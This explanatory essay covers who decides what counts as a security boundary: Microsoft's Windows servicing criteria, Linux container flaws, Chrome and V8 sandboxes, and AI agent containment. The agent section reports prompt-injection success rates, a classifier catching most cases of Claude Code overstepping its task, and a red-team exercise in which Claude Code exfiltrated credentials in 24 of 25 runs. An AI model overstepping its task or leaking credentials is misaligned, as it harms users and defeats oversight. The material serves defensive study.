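# Who decides what counts as a guaranteed security boundary for AI containment

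## Isolation, security boundaries and the promise to repair them

A computer runs code from many sources at the same time, and its owner has no reason to trust all of it equally. Operating systems keep programs and users apart, which security engineers call isolation. Software vendors name some of their isolation mechanisms as security boundaries, which separate code or data of different trust levels and which the vendor intends to repair if someone breaks them. The other mechanisms are best-effort protections, which make an attack harder but come with no promise of repair. A vendor's declaration is its published statement that a mechanism is or is not a security boundary.

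AI companies now make similar claims about the environments that hold their models, and several of those environments failed in 2026. An ordinary shared computer gives a clearer example of what someone promises by making such a claim.

### Keeping one user's files from another

Ana and Ben share a computer. Ana keeps letters from her doctor on it. Ben installs a game, and the game must not read the letters.

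The running game is a process, which is a program in execution with its own portion of memory. To read a file from the disk, a process has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine's memory, storage and devices. The kernel checks whether the user who started the process may open the file. Ben started the game and only Ana may open the file, so the kernel refuses. It also keeps the game out of the memory of Ana's word processor, which holds a copy of the letters while she reads them. Ana's programs and Ben's programs have separate trust levels because neither set has a right to the other's data. The kernel has a higher trust level because both users depend on it.

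If Ana installs the game herself, it runs with her permissions, like every process she starts, so the kernel lets it open the letters just as it lets her word processor. A sandbox addresses this by running a program in a restricted environment, with less access to files, the network and other programs than the person who started it has. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux are two common tools for building sandboxes, and both rely on the machine's ordinary kernel to enforce the extra restrictions.

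A container gives the game its own private view of the system. As Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone explained in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (2017), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, each application in a container can see and affect only itself. Ana's letters do not appear in the game's file system. But the container's weak point is that it uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running AI agents, notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them.

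A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that, according to NIST, mediates access to the physical hardware and isolates the virtual machines from one another. Even if the game took over its own kernel completely, it could reach only its own virtual disk. To get at Ana's letters, it would have to break the hypervisor as well. Some hypervisors are kept small to make this harder. Firecracker emulates only a few devices and starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds, so an operator can use a fresh one for every job. gVisor is a halfway design that puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel, which makes the container somewhat slower.

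These are hard to place in a single ranking from weak to strong. In *SideKernel*, a paper presenting a sandbox for AI coding agents, Prasakis (2026) ranks containers below small virtual machines but declines to rank Seatbelt. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but it also enforces a policy inside that kernel, and which of these matters more depends on the attack.

### What the protection assumes

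A threat model states which attackers and attacks a mechanism should withstand. The kernel's check on Ana's letters is meant to stop a process that Ben started from accessing them. It doesn't protect against a thief who removes the disk and reads it on another machine, which is what disk encryption is for, or against an administrator, who can change the permissions at will. A report that an administrator can read Ana's letters is therefore accurate, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the system.

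The trusted computing base is the other half of the assumption. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For Ana's letters, it includes the processor, the firmware that starts the machine and the kernel. Microsoft also counts administrators in it. "Trusted" means that the protection fails if the base fails, whether or not the base deserves that trust. Ben's game is outside the base because the letters have to stay private however the game behaves. If Ben moves the game into a virtual machine, the virtual machine's own kernel is also outside the base, and the hypervisor is inside it.

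Both lists are partly a matter of choice. Without changing any code, a vendor can shorten the list of things that can count as a break-in by adding administrators to the trusted computing base.

### From a discovered flaw to a payment

If a researcher finds that a game running as Ben can read Ana's letters after all and reports this to the vendor, the vendor's staff decide how to classify the report.

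Microsoft publishes a timetable for handling vulnerability reports. Triage typically takes up to two US business days and determines whether the report describes a security vulnerability that meets the company's criteria for servicing, which means repairing a supported product through an update or guidance without waiting for the next version. A report that passes gets a case number and a case manager. Engineers then try to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity, which takes from a few days to two weeks. Flaws of important or critical severity go to the product team for repair. Microsoft closes the case if the flaw is of low or moderate severity, or if it considers the behaviour intentional. The researcher then sees the status "Complete", which Microsoft also uses for repaired flaws. Writing the fix usually takes longest, and the timetable sets no limit for it. Microsoft most often releases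 the finished update on the second Tuesday of a month.

The flaw may get a CVE, a public identifier that lets vendors, customers and researchers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations authorised to issue these identifiers follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier of the flawed product. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme decides. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can dispute it.

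The CVE Program wants identifiers assigned whether or not a fix exists, so a flaw can have a CVE number and no patch. What counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what was promised, since the definition covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Getting past a detection tool or exploit mitigation known to be imperfect ordinarily does not qualify. A flaw in a product that was never publicly available ordinarily gets no identifier either, so a defect in an AI lab's private test environment would normally not appear in the public record unless it lay in a component that other people also use.

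The vulnerability record is also becoming harder to maintain. NIST (2026), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every one in detail.

Payment comes from a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope. Microsoft pays the first eligible report of a flaw, alone decides which reports qualify, and may pay before it releases a fix. It paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or roughly $8,000 a report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). But a vendor can narrow a bounty or stop it. Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed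 its reviewers, as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

### Three meanings of "guaranteed"

If a vendor tells Ana that the separation between Ben's game and her letters is guaranteed, she could interpret this in three ways.

She could take it to mean that nobody can break the mechanism, which is a claim about the software. A mathematical proof can support that claim for a small component, given assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the trusted computing base. The claim is not believable for a general-purpose operating system with monthly security updates.

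She could take it to mean that the vendor will repair the mechanism if somebody breaks it. That is a claim about the vendor's conduct, and it can be true even if the software has many undiscovered flaws.

Or she could take it to mean that someone will pay her if the mechanism fails. A warranty, an insurance policy or a court judgment could entitle her to that payment, but a bug bounty pays the researcher who found the flaw rather than the person whose letters leaked.

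When platform vendors declare a security boundary, they promise to repair it, though their wording can suggest more. Microsoft's goal for the separation between Windows users is that one user "cannot access or tamper with the code and data of another user" without authorisation, which reads like a claim that the separation is unbreakable. But Microsoft says only that it intends to issue an update or guidance for sufficiently severe flaws, "where commercially reasonable", and it reserves the right to decide otherwise in a given case. It sets no deadline and offers Ana no compensation. "Guaranteed" overstates this commitment, though the commitment still affects which flaws get fixed.

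When an AI lab borrows platform vendors' language of security boundaries, its promise to repair flaws may provide less protection than the same promise provides to Windows customers, at least where the harm from a single escape would be large or hard to undo. Windows runs on a very large number of machines. If a researcher reports a flaw before criminals find it, the update protects nearly all of them, and even after an attack it protects those the attackers have not yet reached. A lab's test environment may be the only one of its kind, and the model inside may be the first to discover the flaw. Repair then protects the next test but does not undo the escape.

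### What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's parts to those of an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the tools correspond to system calls. The program that runs the loop corresponds to the kernel and decides which requests to allow.

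In the running example, though, the agent resembles the game that Ana installed herself. She wants it to act for her, so it needs some of her access. An agent that writes software is of little use without access to files, a command line and usually a network. The general-purpose assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined also need passwords or keys for their owner's accounts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by the developer of the Claude models, shows this trade-off in the company's own products. Code that Claude runs for the claude.ai website executes in a temporary container on the company's servers, where it can do little damage but also cannot touch the user's files. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and gets a folder that the user selects. If the agent goes wrong, it can still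 wreck that folder, but the containment is meant to protect everything else, at least until the user connects further services.

Containment limits what an agent can reach, and a containment claim has to cover two directions. One set of limits protects the host machine from whatever runs inside the environment. The other keeps the data inside from leaving and protects outsiders from the agent, using egress controls, which are rules or devices that limit which outside systems the environment can contact. Prasakis treats these as two separate boundaries, and one can fail without the other. Anthropic describes a case in which files left Cowork through an address that the product had to be able to contact. The virtual machine held, but the company's own filter on outgoing traffic failed, and the company repaired it.

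Developers also train models to refuse harmful instructions, give them written rules, and run classifiers, which are smaller models that watch for dangerous requests or actions. These measures influence what an agent tends to do but don't change what it can reach. Pirch and colleagues point out that the written rules in an agent's configuration files work as suggestions, which later text can override.

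Anthropic's figures illustrate the difference. On a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time in single attempts and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones. A classifier that approves or blocks actions in the coding agent Claude Code caught roughly 83% of cases where the model overstepped its task. Human supervision did not make up for the misses, since users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a task that a tester had designed to send credentials outside the company. Claude completed it in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so it contained nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. Limiting outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped it.

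This is why Anthropic puts limits on the environment first and training second, and why Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary whatever the reason for its behaviour. A credential that never enters the environment cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself. The software that enforces these limits has flaws too, but somebody can report such a flaw, give it a number, repair it and check the repair. It is much less clear what it would mean to "repair" a 5% success rate. A promise to fix what breaks therefore suits containment well but training badly, which is a reason for a lab to state which of its safeguards rely on containment and which on training.

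None of this helps if users don't turn containment on. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 AI coding agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from the author's professional and university circles, so the figure is a rough signal at best.

### Who could decide

For Ana's letters, the platform vendor decides what counts as a boundary, because it wrote the kernel and only it can ship a new one to everybody. With an AI agent, more parties share the authority. Cowork's virtual machine depends on hypervisors from the makers of macOS and Windows, who decide whether an escape from one is a flaw they will fix. Anthropic added the filter on outgoing traffic and decides what to promise about it. The customer chooses which folder to share, and a company's administrators can restrict that choice. The weakest of these decisions can undo the others, and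 a lab may well claim containment that relies on a mechanism the mechanism's own vendor calls best-effort.

Certifiers, regulators and courts could also help decide what counts as a guaranteed boundary, even though they built none of it. A certifier could check an environment against a published standard and vouch for the result. A regulator could require a lab to declare its boundaries or to meet a minimum standard. After some harm, a court could rule that a company owed its customers or the public a working boundary, regardless of what the company's documents called the mechanism.

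## How Microsoft decides what counts as a Windows security boundary

Microsoft's decision about Ana's letters rests on a public document, the Security Servicing Criteria for Windows. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), whose staff triage incoming reports, applies it to flaws in up-to-date, supported versions of Windows. For each flaw, Microsoft asks two questions:

1. Does the flaw violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature?
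2. Is it severe enough?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. If either answer is no, by default it will issue neither and will consider fixing the flaw in the next version of Windows. James Forshaw (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, warned that the next major version might or might not fix such flaws. Microsoft can therefore leave a severe flaw unpatched if it has not promised to defend the affected component, or a minor flaw unpatched even if it has made that promise.

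### The ten boundaries

Microsoft names ten security boundaries in Windows and states a goal for each in about one sentence. Most of these goals are to prevent one party from accessing or tampering with another's code and data.

| Boundary | Who or what has to stay out | What the boundary protects |
|---|---|---|
| Network | An unauthorised machine on the network | The customer's device |
| Kernel | A program without administrator rights | The kernel |
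| Process | An unauthorised program | Another running program |
| AppContainer | A program inside this Windows sandbox | Everything outside the sandbox, except what the program's capabilities allow |
| User | A user without authorisation | Another user's code and data |
| Session | A logon session without authorisation | Another logon session |
| Web browser | An unauthorised website | Other websites' data and the sandbox of the Edge browser |
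| Virtual machine | An unauthorised virtual machine | Another virtual machine on the same host |
| Virtual Secure Mode | Code at a lower trust level | Memory that a higher level has marked private |
| Virtualization-based security (VBS) | Code outside a protected program or enclave | Whatever the protected program has not chosen to share |

The last two rows need some explanation. Windows can use Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, to divide a single installation into levels. The ordinary kernel runs at the lower level, and a smaller one, the Secure Kernel, runs at the higher level and protects secrets stored there. An attacker who takes over the ordinary kernel should still be unable to read them.

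Microsoft's security goals are so brief that they leave gaps. In the goal for virtual machines, Microsoft mentions only other virtual machines, not the host. But in a companion document on severity ratings, it describes a virtual machine running code on the host as "effectively defeating the virtualization security boundary", so readers need both documents to know what the boundary covers.

### Features with and without a promise

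Microsoft also intends to service a group of security features that build on the boundaries. These include BitLocker, the disk encryption that would protect Ana's letters from a thief, and Secure Boot, which lets only authorised code run before Windows starts. Microsoft includes a feature in this group if it expects no design limitation to prevent the feature from achieving its goal.

Microsoft calls sixteen other features defense-in-depth, or best-effort protections, and they have no servicing plan. Many of them make a flaw harder to exploit. Address space layout randomization, for example, puts a program's memory at unpredictable locations, so an attacker who has found a flaw does not know which location to target. Microsoft leaves these features out because a bypass poses no direct risk by itself. The attacker still has to find a flaw in a real boundary or trick somebody into letting them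 in.

Customers cannot tell from a feature's purpose which group it belongs to. AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control both restrict which programs may run. Microsoft intends to fix bypasses of Application Control, except those that need administrator rights or use programs the policy permits. It has no plan to fix bypasses of AppLocker.

### What Microsoft leaves off the list

Microsoft also names three things that are not security boundaries: Windows Server Containers, the separation between administrators and the ordinary kernel, and the Hyper-V Administrators group, whose members manage virtual machines without being full administrators. It lists these because people often mistake them for boundaries, and it warns that the list is incomplete. A component is not a boundary unless Microsoft has explicitly named it as one.

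This default keeps the promise manageable, since Windows has far more components than anyone could list. It also lets Microsoft ship a new form of isolation without promising anything about it. A researcher who breaks an unlisted component has to show that the flaw also violates something on the list.

### One hostile tenant in two kinds of container

Suppose a hosting company runs programs for many customers on one Windows server, and one customer is hostile. An AI agent that its operator does not trust would be in much the same position as that customer.

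If the company uses Windows Server Containers, a flaw in the shared kernel can let the hostile program reach the host and possibly other customers' data. Microsoft has declared that these containers are not a security boundary, so its response to an escape depends on whether the program had administrator rights. If it did, Microsoft's container documentation classes the escape as a "non-security bug", which the company fixes through ordinary maintenance. If it did not, MSRC investigates the escape under the servicing criteria.

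A Hyper-V isolated container runs the same container inside a small virtual machine. To reach the host, the hostile program needs a second flaw, in the virtualization software. That flaw violates the virtual machine boundary. If it lets the program run code on the host, Microsoft rates it Critical, and the answer to both questions is yes. Microsoft patched a flaw of this kind in July 2026. According to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), it let an attacker with few privileges take over the host from a virtual machine, and it scored 9.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's common severity scale.

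Microsoft advises anyone with hostile tenants to use Hyper-V isolation, and it has followed this advice itself. Martinez (2020), in *Security for Windows containers using Hyper-V Isolation*, explained that Microsoft's App Service, which hosts many customers' applications, runs their Windows containers in Hyper-V isolation. However, default settings did not always follow this advice. When Forshaw examined Windows containers, programs ran as administrator by default, and the enterprise edition of Docker, a popular container tool, defaulted to the shared kernel. A company that kept both defaults was using the arrangement for which Microsoft promised the least security.

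MSRC agreed to service escapes by programs without administrator rights only after a dispute. Daniel Prizmant, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, had published an escape from Windows Server Containers, and a colleague told Google that its cloud service was vulnerable to the flaw. Microsoft had not patched it because it did not consider such escapes serviceable. Google's engineers thought of running containers without administrator rights, and Forshaw set out to test whether that would be enough.

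Forshaw found four flaws and reported one immediately, because it let an ordinary user gain privileges inside the container, which a promise Microsoft had already made covered. Two others were escapes from the container, and Forshaw saw "little point" in reporting them if Microsoft would not fix them. After what Forshaw called "much back and forth", MSRC decided to treat an escape by a non-administrator as a privilege escalation, which it would fix. Microsoft had fixed all four flaws by March 2021. Prizmant's original escape still did not qualify, because it needed administrator rights.

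Forshaw concluded that Microsoft was right not to call these containers a boundary, because the shared kernel exposes so much to attackers. His view is good evidence for the decision because he had just argued with Microsoft about its consequences.

### Administrators and inherited weakness

Microsoft argues that administrators should be trusted because they already control the device's security. They can switch off protections or uninstall updates, so there is little point in defending the ordinary kernel against them. Microsoft therefore does not consider a security boundary crossed when an attacker who starts with administrator rights gains control of that kernel.

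The exclusion also affects features that depend on the kernel. Shielded Virtual Machines are supposed to protect a virtual machine's secrets from malware on the host and from malicious administrators at the company that runs it. Microsoft explains that they rely on administrators being unable to compromise the kernel, or a process that supports the virtual machine and is guarded by a mechanism called Protected Process Light. Microsoft does not service the separation between administrators and the kernel, or Protected Process Light, by default, so it does not service Shielded Virtual Machines by default either.

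Virtualization-based security (VBS) is different because the hypervisor enforces it from below the ordinary kernel. Microsoft does intend to defend the Secure Kernel against administrators. In 2024 this distinction led Microsoft to opposite decisions on two findings from one research project. Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach had found a way to take over the Windows Update process and replace current system files with older, flawed versions. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) acknowledged that an attacker with administrator rights could use such replacements to access data that VBS protects. Microsoft gave this flaw a CVE and began blocking the old files. But according to SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024), Microsoft had still not patched the takeover of Windows Update that October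 because it did not cross a defined boundary.

SafeBreach objected that this definition was too narrow. According to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*, its complaint was that the definition ignores malware that has obtained administrator rights and uses them to undermine the system's defences. Microsoft's reasoning works well when the administrator owns the computer and is entitled to change it, but less well when the administrator is an intruder. SafeBreach also pointed out that Microsoft has spent years making the kernel harder for such intruders to compromise. The company evidently thinks the attack matters, though it hasn't promised to fix every route an attacker could take.

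### How severe a flaw has to be

Microsoft calls its severity scale a bug bar. The ratings that matter most are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, and usually only the top two qualify for servicing. Microsoft has separate lists for servers and for client software, and in January 2026 it added one for hardware. Flaws in virtual machines on a server illustrate the upper end:

- **Critical:** a virtual machine can run code on the host.
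- **Important:** a virtual machine can read the memory of the host or of another virtual machine, or can make either of them stop working.

On an ordinary computer like Ana's, Microsoft would rate a flaw that let Ben's game read her letters as Important. If the game could find out only whether a particular file existed, the flaw would be Moderate, and Microsoft would by default issue no update, even if Ben could learn that Ana has a file called "biopsy results". The rating depends on the kind of access an attacker gains, not on what the information means to the victim.

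The conditions of an attack can change the rating. Some flaws drop from Critical to Important if the victim has to click through warnings. A flaw gets a higher rating if an attacker can combine it with something Windows does by design to produce a worse result. Microsoft publishes a separate index for the probability of an attack, which doesn't always match the severity. For example, the July 2026 update also repaired a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that scored only 5.3 on the CVSS scale although attackers were already using it.

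Microsoft's Moderate category also includes what it calls security assurances. These are features that customers expect to protect them because Microsoft has told them, "explicitly or implicitly", that they can rely on them. Microsoft thus accepts that it can create expectations without formally declaring a boundary. But a flaw that only violates such an expectation normally doesn't qualify for an update, though Microsoft says it may publish an advisory.

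Microsoft's bar for servicing a flaw is not completely fixed. In Huntress' *When "Moderate" Means "Sometimes"*, a researcher described reporting a flaw that could leak login credentials. Microsoft rated it Moderate and declined to service it, even though it had recently serviced a similar flaw with the same rating. When the researcher asked why, MSRC replied that "different factors" sometimes led to exceptions, but did not say what they were in this case.

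### The discretion Microsoft keeps

Microsoft does not have to act even if the answer to both questions is yes. It does not define the "commercially reasonable" condition on its promise, and it can decide otherwise in a given case based on its own assessment of the risk. It can also decide at any stage that the flaw does not warrant immediate servicing. The criteria include no procedure for appealing such a decision.

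This discretion has sometimes helped researchers. In 2021 it let MSRC accept Forshaw's container escapes before Microsoft had changed its published criteria. A rigid list would have been more predictable but would have left those flaws open longer. The drawback is that outsiders can use the criteria to predict Microsoft's usual decision but can't hold the company to it.

### Who shaped the list

Microsoft was drawing these distinctions long before it published them together. In 2007 the Windows engineer Mark Russinovich defined a security boundary, in Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, as a wall that code and data can pass through only if a security policy authorises it. His main example was the separation between users. He added that if a mechanism is not a boundary, ways around it are not security bugs, "regardless of ease or scope".

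Russinovich was explaining why two new protections in Windows Vista, including the User Account Control prompts, were not boundaries. Microsoft had left openings in them so that older programs would keep working and the system would not be too inconvenient to use. The abstract of one of his talks, in Microsoft's *Technet Spotlight On Demand Video*, also gives compatibility and user experience as the reasons boundaries are hard to define. The list has therefore always depended on what Microsoft was willing to ask of its customers as well as on what its engineers could build.

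On 12 June 2018 Microsoft published a draft and invited researchers to comment. It listed eight boundaries, according to Threatpost. The user and VBS boundaries were not yet among them. In TechTarget's *Security Servicing Commitment clarifies Microsoft patch policy*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, said that much of the content was already public but had never been in one place. He also wanted Microsoft to commit to faster repairs, but it did not. Brian Gorenc of Trend Micro saw a risk that telling people what Microsoft would not fix could attract attention to those areas, but he thought such flaws were very unlikely to affect users.

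The draft made a firmer promise than the current text, which is much easier for Microsoft to honour. The draft was titled "Security Servicing Commitments for Windows", but "Commitments" had become "Criteria" by the time Microsoft published the official version on 10 September 2018. In the draft, as quoted in The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), the test was whether a flaw would "violate a promise made by a security boundary", and Microsoft said a qualifying flaw "will be addressed" in all affected and supported products. In the current text, the test is whether a flaw violates a "goal or intent", Microsoft's "intent is to address" it, and the words about commercial reasonableness have replaced "all". These changes are not in the revision history, so Microsoft probably made most of them before September 2018. Nate Warfield of MSRC credited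 teams across Microsoft and thanked researchers for feedback that had made the criteria clearer, but did not say which changes came from them.

Warfield called the criteria a "living document", and Microsoft has recorded four revisions since:

- In January 2019 it declared Windows Server Containers and the separation between administrators and the kernel to be non-boundaries.
- In January 2020 it added the Hyper-V Administrators group to the non-boundaries.
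- In May 2021, two months after fixing the last of Forshaw's flaws, it revised its description of container security. The text now states that normal Windows boundaries apply to an unprivileged program inside a container.
- In October 2024 it added the Secure Kernel to the kernel boundary and named the VBS boundary. This came eight months after SafeBreach reported its findings, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

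The copy on Microsoft's website in January 2026 still listed its latest revision as October 2024. Microsoft went beyond that list in June 2026, when it issued a CVE for a bypass of Administrator Protection, a newer Windows feature that the January copy does not mention.

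## How other platforms classify the same kinds of isolation

Microsoft declined to call Windows Server Containers a security boundary because they share the host's kernel. Linux containers also share the host's kernel, but the people who make and use Linux container software have reached several different decisions, sometimes about the same flaw.

### One set of container flaws, several answers

Docker and many other Linux container tools use a small program called runc to start containers. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (November 2025) announced three flaws in runc that could let a program break out of its container completely. The flaws endangered people who ran containers from untrusted sources.

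The runc maintainers classified all three flaws as high-severity vulnerabilities, scored each at 7.3 out of 10 and released more than 20 patches. Sarai warned that the score reflected runc's own threat model. Anyone scoring the same flaws for Docker, or for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, would probably get a much higher score.

The maintainers also contacted the developers of similar programs. Two of these, crun and youki, had comparable flaws, and their developers prepared patches. LXC, an older container system, appeared to have similar bugs, but its developers count such escapes as security issues only if the container has a user namespace, a Linux feature that lets a program act as administrator inside its container with only an ordinary user's rights outside. They consider a container without one fundamentally insecure. Sarai found this policy understandable.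 It resembles MSRC's eventual policy for Windows containers, under which an escape counts only if the program lacked administrator rights.

The Linux kernel's CVE team did not classify the flaws, since runc is a separate program. GitHub assigned the CVE number for at least one of them, according to the record republished by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Even if the flaw had been in the kernel, a CVE number from the kernel team would not have been evidence that a security guarantee had been broken. *CVEs*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the team is "overly cautious" and numbers every bug fix that it identifies as a possible security issue. The team leaves users to work out which of these matter to them.

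Docker (2025) shipped the repaired runc on the day of the public announcement and described the flaws as high-severity vulnerabilities. It treats escapes through its own code the same way. Its security announcements for 2026 include two Docker Desktop flaws that let code in a container run on the host, each with a CVE. On 24 November, Docker (2026) fixed another flaw that let a process in a container cause changes to a host directory that the container was only supposed to read.

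Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave the answer closest to Microsoft's. It wrote in its bulletin on the runc flaws, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate its customers from one another. The flaws therefore created no risk between customers. AWS still supplied fixes for nine products, including its own version of Linux and its machine-learning service, with most of the updates due between 5 and 25 November. It told customers who use containers to separate their own workloads to ask their operating system vendor for updates.

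AWS and Microsoft mean different things by "not a security boundary." Microsoft uses the phrase to say which flaws it will not normally service. AWS uses it to explain why a flaw it is fixing doesn't threaten the separation it sells. Docker and AWS don't really disagree about how dangerous the runc flaws were. Docker has to repair the container software it distributes, while AWS sells separation between customers and doesn't rely on containers to provide it. The people most exposed were AWS customers who had used containers as a boundary themselves, because AWS had made no promise about that use.

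### What the Linux kernel's developers guarantee

Every Linux container depends on the kernel, whose developers publish their nearest equivalent to Microsoft's criteria in *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation. They use the word "guarantees", which Microsoft avoids. On a Linux computer the guarantees would cover Ana's letters, since an ordinary user can keep stored files, data in memory and network communications private from other ordinary users. The developers also guarantee that a user without special rights cannot change the kernel's memory or shut the machine down.

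The kernel developers' list does not include containers. The developers mention user namespaces but exclude most of what people can do with them, as well as anything the administrator account does outside such a namespace. That last exclusion could cover a program running as administrator in an ordinary Docker container. But Docker removes many of the administrator's special rights inside a container, and the developers do promise to restrain users who lack those rights. The wording therefore leaves unclear whether they guarantee containers as a security boundary.

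Some of the other exclusions resemble Microsoft's. Bypassing a hardening measure does not count as a vulnerability if the attacker gains nothing else from it. An attack that requires physical access does not count either, unless the owner has configured the machine to resist one. The kernel's countermeasures are best-effort when the processor fails to keep data separate. The developers still want reports of excluded problems and will treat them as ordinary bugs.

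The kernel's developers drew these lines more clearly because they had run short of time to read reports, not because the kernel had become weaker or stronger. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's bug-reporting instructions, Tarreau (2026) explained that automated tools were producing more security reports, most of which should have been ordinary bug reports. The new definition of a security bug arrived with Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

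### Isolation designed for hostile code

AWS relies on virtual machines for much of the separation between its customers, including those created by Firecracker, which it built to run many customers' code on the same hardware. Firecracker's designers assume the code inside a virtual machine is malicious from the moment it starts. Google built gVisor for similar work. gVisor adds a second kernel that, according to Docker, handles most of a program's requests and passes only a restricted set to the host.

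Firecracker and gVisor both reduce the amount of code that a hostile program can attack directly. A program in an ordinary container can send the host's kernel hundreds of kinds of request, and a flaw in how the kernel handles any of them may let the program escape. No maintainer can inspect all of that code closely. Firecracker and gVisor depend on much less code being correct, so their makers can more reasonably call them security boundaries and defend them.

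Docker now offers both kinds of isolation. It runs AI agents in small virtual machines and calls the virtual machine the "primary trust boundary". Inside it, the agent can act as administrator and install any software. One reason for the change is that customers wanted to run something new in the same containers. An agent that builds software often needs to start containers of its own, which requires its own copy of Docker's background service, the daemon. According to the company's documentation, as quoted by a contributor to Docker's blog, containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon".

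Docker lists openings in the boundary, such as the folder the user shares and the network connections the user permits. Agents in separate virtual machines can also share a store of instructions and scripts. An agent that can write to that store can influence the others, so Docker places all of them within the same trust boundary. Docker wrote its own software to run these virtual machines instead of using Firecracker, so Firecracker's security record is not evidence about the security of Docker's virtual machines.

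### Chrome after Spectre

Web browsers also run untrusted code next to valuable data. For example, an advertisement on a news page must not be able to read the user's email in another tab. Chrome has long run web pages in restricted processes, but at first pages from several sites could share a process, and checks in Chrome's own software kept them apart.

In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let code infer the contents of memory it has no permission to read. A hostile page could now learn secrets from its own process without violating any of Chrome's checks. The engineers who work on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, tried to prevent this in software. In 2019 they concluded that they could not do so reliably and that code should be assumed able to read any data in its process.

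By then Google had already moved the boundary by turning on Site Isolation in Chrome for desktop computers in 2018. Site Isolation gives each website its own process and relies on the operating system to keep sites apart. Google could act within months because it had been developing the feature for years. It estimated that the extra processes would increase memory use by 10–13%. Phones have less memory to spare, so in 2019 Chrome for Android isolated only sites where users entered passwords, and only on phones with enough memory. The same two websites could therefore be strongly separated on a laptop and more weakly separated on a cheap phone. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* lists Site Isolation bypasses among the types of flaw that earn a reward.

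### A sandbox that is not yet a boundary

V8 remained a weak point. According to V8's developers, all the Chrome exploits caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a process that displays web pages, and 60% of those flaws were in V8. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and a subtle logic error in the translation can produce machine code that writes to the wrong part of memory. Rewriting V8 in a safer programming language would not prevent this, because V8 generates the faulty code itself.

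The developers therefore assumed that attackers would keep corrupting V8's memory and tried to limit the damage. The V8 sandbox confines that memory to one region. Inside the region, V8 replaces direct memory addresses with distances from the region's start or with references to a protected table outside it. An attacker who controls everything in the region should still be unable to change anything outside it. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less.

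Google began offering bounties for the V8 sandbox in April 2024, about two years after Chrome started using it by default. V8's developers called that version of Chrome a sort of beta release for the sandbox and wrote that issues remained "before it becomes a strong security boundary". In November 2024 Google relaxed the rules to reward any demonstrated memory corruption outside the sandbox, but said it still did not consider the sandbox a full boundary. In August 2026 V8's developers still described what counts as a violation without using the word "boundary".

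The sandbox's developers count only harmful writes outside the region as violations, not reads. They assume that attackers can already read the rest of the process's memory, for example through hardware flaws of the kind that Spectre exposed. An attacker could therefore steal a password from the same process while the sandbox worked as intended, so Site Isolation has to keep other websites' passwords out of that process.

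Google was in effect paying researchers to help it learn whether it could later guarantee the sandbox as a security boundary. This worked because the developers had made the sandbox testable. They stated what an attacker can do, supplied a tool that gives testers the same powers, and built a mode that detects damage outside the region. They can run such tests automatically after every change, so if they eventually declare the sandbox a security boundary, they will have years of results to base that decision on.

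### Confidential computing and physical access

Unlike most forms of isolation, which are meant to protect a computer's owner from the programs on it, confidential computing is meant to protect a customer from the computer's owner. A cloud company controls the hypervisor, so it can normally read the memory of any virtual machine it hosts. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the memory with keys that stay inside the processor. The processor can also sign a statement about what it is running, which the customer can check remotely.

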